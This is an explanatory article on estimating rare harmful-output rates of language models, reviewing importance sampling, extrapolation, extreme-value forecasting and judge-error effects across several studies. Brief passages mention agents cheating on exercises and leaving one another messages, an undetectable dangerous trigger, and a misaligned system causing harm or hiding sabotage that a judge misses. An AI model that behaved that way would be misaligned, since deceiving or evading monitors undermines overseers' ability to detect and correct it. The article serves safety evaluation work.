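Testers can run a language model directly, so they don't need a simulator like those for cars and aircraft. They can also calculate the exact probability of any particular answer to a prompt, whereas they can only estimate how often drivers run red lights. But what users will ask is as hard to predict as traffic, so testers can measure the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt more reliably than the chance across all the prompts a model will receive.

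Developers usually measure failure rates by counting failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an OpenAI test in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of a model's answers to 100,000 prompts. The paper also cites a study in which one kind of misbehaviour never occurred in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 900.

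### Rare prompts and rare answers

Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. The first always answers harmfully, but only to one prompt in 100,000. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering harmfully to 1% of prompts. In both cases:

overall rate = sum over all prompts of (share of conversations with that prompt) × (chance of a harmful answer to it)

A tester who gives either chatbot 10,000 different prompts, once each, has about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Repeating each prompt 1,000 times would almost certainly produce a harmful answer from the second chatbot, because about 100 of the prompts would be risky and each would produce one harmful answer on average. Repetition would not help with the first chatbot, which needs to be tested on more distinct prompts.

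### Searching for rare prompts

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model's output has some property when that property is too rare to show up in a random sample. Webb and colleagues studied the problem in computer vision, and five years later Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced it for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The tester specifies a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no test of the output, then estimates how likely a random input from that distribution is to produce a "yes".

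Wu and Hilton used three tiny models that always chose the highest-scoring token, so the output depended only on the input. They tried eight kinds of random input, one of which began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued with random capital letters and punctuation. For each kind, they wanted to estimate how often a particular token would come next. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

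Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token likely, sampled from those and reweighted the results, as testers do with simulated crashes. One method treated each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other accounted for how tokens combine and did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which are a kind of joint condition.

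Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not look for a failing input. The main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record its activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its final scores.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives *n*² artificial sets.
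4. Count the share of these sets that would make the target token win.

With 65,000 inputs, this gives over 4 billion combinations. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts take extreme values, and each part does so on 1 in 10,000 inputs. The method would estimate the token's probability as 1 in 100 million, but if the extremes always occur together, the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

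Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the score was:

error = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer measuring an unknown risk would not have.

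They remain interested in extrapolation because a search sometimes cannot succeed. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model might likewise have a dangerous trigger that no search would find. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate came from importance sampling, this would amount to training on failures that a search has found, which developers already do.

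The experiments are still far from testing real harms. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the failure was the output of a single token, which a developer could simply block. Most harmful answers consist of many tokens that are harmless individually.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare answers to a fixed prompt. They put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. Each model first gave one answer to each question, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

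The table shows the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 5 questions when asked once and to about 230 when asked repeatedly. A question counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its answers were refusals, so the 74.0% does not mean that users would usually get a harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the questions, but this does not prove that it is safe on them. For each of those questions, the rule of three only puts the rate of harmful answers below 3 in 10,000.

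More sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 answers per question, the order reversed. A company that chose between them after a quick test could pick the one that fails on more questions once millions of people use it.

All five are small models that answer without written reasoning, and the test covered single questions rather than conversations. The percentages may therefore have little bearing on the leading systems, though the testing method could apply to them.

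### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose 25 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, with an average weight of 0.002. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 25 × 0.002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

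In tests, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and the reduction was largest when the behaviour was rarest. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

Counting harmful answers among 10,000 can check the estimates only down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. For one question, the method estimated that Phi-4's probability of harm was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting. Low counts are also imprecise. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

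Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each. The new wordings generally kept the meaning and were not attempts to trick the model being tested, but they could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst of the 25 wordings raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability from 0.02% to 45%. A typical rewording would matter less, but users will phrase the same request in many more than 25 ways, and measuring one wording shows little about the others.

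### Forecasting from a small sample of prompts

Since developers cannot test every prompt, they have to predict the worst cases from the prompts they have tested. Let *F* be the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful answer is no higher than some threshold. If a model receives *n* independent prompts, the chance that at least one is above the threshold is:

1 − *F*^*n*

If 1% of prompts are above the threshold, a sample of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But if none of the tested prompts is above the threshold, *F* appears to be 1, and the formula gives zero however many prompts the model will receive.

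Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to estimate risks beyond the tested range. This branch of statistics shows that, for many kinds of distribution, the largest values in a big sample follow one of a few known patterns. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000 for 100 of them, above 1 in 1,000 for ten and above 1 in 100 for one. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in the chance of harm. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has more than a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm. The developer's test would probably include no prompts that dangerous, but 100,000 users sending one prompt each would send about ten.

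The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. Users might invent a trick unlike any in the test, and prompts using it could be far more dangerous than forecast. Jones and colleagues also needed to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each tested prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling took too much computation, so they instead used the probability that the model would write one fixed, hand-picked answer. This leaves out every other harmful answer the model could give.

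Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, because the 70% was only a little over twice as large as the 30%, and the random split meant that nearly every question in the larger group also had rewordings in the smaller one. A developer may need to predict a model's behaviour on a million times as many prompts as it tested, some on new subjects.

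### Finding varied failures

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method for finding rare harmful answers without estimating how likely they are. Ordinary sampling mostly repeats the same refusal, so the method uses the model's internal states and token probabilities to favour answers that differ in meaning. With 64 answers per prompt, it exposed unsafe behaviour on at least 97% as many prompts as ordinary sampling did with 1,024, using 8–29% of the compute.

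The method deliberately picks unusual answers, so the share of harmful ones among the 64 is not a failure rate. But the variety is useful for fixing models. After Hajra and colleagues trained a model on the failures their method had found, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% after training on failures from ordinary sampling.

### Reaching one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities. They also used an altered copy of the model for importance sampling, but they repeatedly adjusted the copy's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the event more common while limiting how much the copy differed from the original.

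Small differences between the original and the copy matter because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every token. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the original than under the copy, the answer's weight is about 21,000. A few such answers can dominate the estimate.

To check their results, Yang and colleagues mostly chose events whose probability they could find without waiting for the events to happen. One kind was a particular token appearing anywhere in a 50-token passage. At each step, the model gives a probability for that token even when it writes a different one. They added up these probabilities until the token first appeared, then averaged the totals over many passages to get the event's true probability. For example, if the token has a 1 in 50 billion chance at each of 50 steps, the total is 1 in a billion.

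For token events with probabilities from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. But with 128 passages per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a very old model, about one in 20 estimates of the rarest events was wrong by a factor of more than 16.

The method also needs a signal that increases as the copy gets closer to the event. For a token, the signal is the token's probability. For an AI agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the copy for issuing a delete command, which any such failure would require. If an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, that signal would steer the search away from that kind of failure.

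### Measuring whether safety training worked

Reichherzer and colleagues designed their method for developers who have trained a model to avoid a failure. Their main example is code that checks a secret password. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so the time it takes can leak information about the password. A careful check avoids this by always taking the same time. The model typically made no such mistake in 2,000 attempts, either before or after training, so counting mistakes could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that the training had helped.

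The method uses token probabilities from the two versions to define a series of models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. The tester measures the failure rate *P* at one point in the series and the slope *s* of its logarithm, then extrapolates back over the distance *d* to the trained model:

estimated rate = *P* × e^(−*sd*)

For example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at a distance of 5.5. With a hypothetical slope of 1.6, the estimated rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 1.8 in 100,000. If the average slope over the whole distance were actually 1.8, the true rate would be a third of that.

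For each of the same 124 failures, the tester calculates how quickly the logarithm of its probability changes along the series. The average of these results is the slope for the overall failure rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000. The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same outputs, and on one programming task it gave an estimate 77 times too low. The 95% interval was also far too low, so a tester would have had no warning of the error. The altered model used for importance sampling often failed, but in different ways from the trained model. Similarly, a tester who makes one kind of robot crash common in a simulator can miss another kind.

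Extrapolation was only 31% too high in that case. But it was five times too high on the same task for a version of the model from earlier in its training, while importance sampling was close to the truth. The tester could run both methods and distrust the answer when they disagree. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

### Testing a model from outside

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model will write at extreme length or repeat itself endlessly, which wastes computing time. The method only requires sending prompts and reading responses. A program turns random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens, and subset simulation then works towards the prompts that cause the longest or most repetitive responses.

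For one model, OLMo-3-7B, the longest tenth of responses were over 479 tokens. Among further responses beyond that length, the longest tenth were over 992. Of the next group, 38.5% reached 20,000, which gives:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385

This took 2,800 prompts. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 11 such responses from that many prompts, so the method saved little. It helped more with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, where the estimate was about 3 in 10,000 after 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one case from the same number.

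The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four set-ups, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those set-ups covered. Length also suits subset simulation because near misses are easy to identify, whereas a polite refusal may not show how close the model came to a harmful answer.

| Work | What varies | Access needed | Checked against | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
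| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Weights | 4.3 billion random inputs | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Weights | 10,000 answers per question | 1 in 10,000 (lower estimates unchecked) |
| Hajra and colleagues | Answers | Internal states and token probabilities | 1,024 answers per prompt | No estimate |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Weights | Separately calculated probabilities | 1 in a billion |
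| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers | Token probabilities from two versions | Direct counts | A few in 100,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Prompts and responses only | Direct sampling in four set-ups | About 2 in 10,000 |

The two methods that reached probabilities of one in a billion were tested mainly on whether a particular token appears. An outside auditor of a closed model could use only the last method in the table, unless the developer granted more access.

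### A judge that is wrong once in 1,000

An estimate of harm also depends on whoever decides which answers are harmful. Suppose a model's true rate is 1 in 10,000, and a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million answers:

- real harmful answers: 100
- harmless answers flagged by mistake: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The judge flags about 1,100 answers, but only 9% of them are harmful, so the measured rate is 11 times too high. If the developer then halves the true rate, the number of flags falls only from 1,100 to 1,050, which makes the improvement hard to see. More samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

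The tester could subtract the expected false alarms, but would have to know the judge's error rate very accurately. If the tester knows only that the rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to 2 in 10,000. Measuring the error rate to within 10% would take about 100,000 answers that people had confirmed as harmless.

Having people check the flagged answers takes less work. If they read a random 100 of the 1,100 and find nine harmful ones, the estimate drops to about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of around 30%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge didn't flag.

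Importance sampling does not remove the problem and can make it harder to notice. Suppose half of the altered copy's answers are harmful and half are refusals. Refusals make up nearly all of the original model's answers, so each has an average weight of about 2. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the judge flags no refusals as harmful, in which case the estimate is about right. Otherwise, each false alarm adds about 2/1,000 to the estimate, or 20 times the true rate.

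Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and their results put a rough limit on how often their judge wrongly flagged answers as harmful. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 answers from every model, nearly every question would have had at least one flagged answer after 10,000 tries. But 82% of questions to Olmo-3-7B had none, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 on its answers. At that rate, about 68% of questions to Llama-3.1-8B would still have had a real harmful answer, compared with the reported 74.0%. But the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's answers, especially if more of them were borderline.

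A program can avoid most of these errors by testing for something definite, such as a particular token or an unsafe line of code, but many harms have no test this clear.

### When the prompts change

Even with a perfect judge, a test measures the failure rate only for the prompts it includes. Suppose a model answers one unusual kind of prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and only 1 in a million prompts is of that kind. Those prompts lead to one harmful answer per 10 million prompts overall. If somebody posts such a prompt online and the share of that kind rises to 1 in 1,000, the same model gives one harmful answer per 10,000 prompts.

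When Eshra and colleagues changed the program that generated their prompts, one Nemotron model's estimated chance of an extremely long response fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They therefore offer their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as predictions of what users will see.

Recent real conversations would make a better test. Eshra and colleagues cite OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will have after release. The simulation becomes imprecise for very rare behaviour. A developer could combine the two approaches by sorting real prompts into kinds and estimating how often rare failures occur within each. If the mix of prompts later changed, the developer could update the overall rate without repeating every test, though a new kind of prompt would need new measurements.

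### Failures that nobody has defined

To use any of the estimators, a tester must first have a test for failure. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, a tester could have measured precisely how often an agent cheats on an exercise without learning that agents might leave one another messages.

A broad definition of failure helps to some extent. Wu and Hilton suggest defining failure by another model's output, for example by asking GPT-4 whether a piece of code contains bugs, so that the tester doesn't have to list every kind of bug. Asking a judge whether an answer is harmful could also catch harms that nobody had listed, if the judge can detect them. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a judge does not detect.

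With importance sampling, the altered copy of the model must also produce each kind of failure more often than the original does. A copy that gives dangerous advice more often may be no more likely to hide a flaw in a program, so the estimate could leave out nearly all the sabotage.

Testers may still discover new failure modes while measuring known ones, because measurement requires them to generate many failures. Yang and colleagues note that the search for failures may reveal specific ways a model reaches them. To benefit from this, testers have to read the failures as well as count them.
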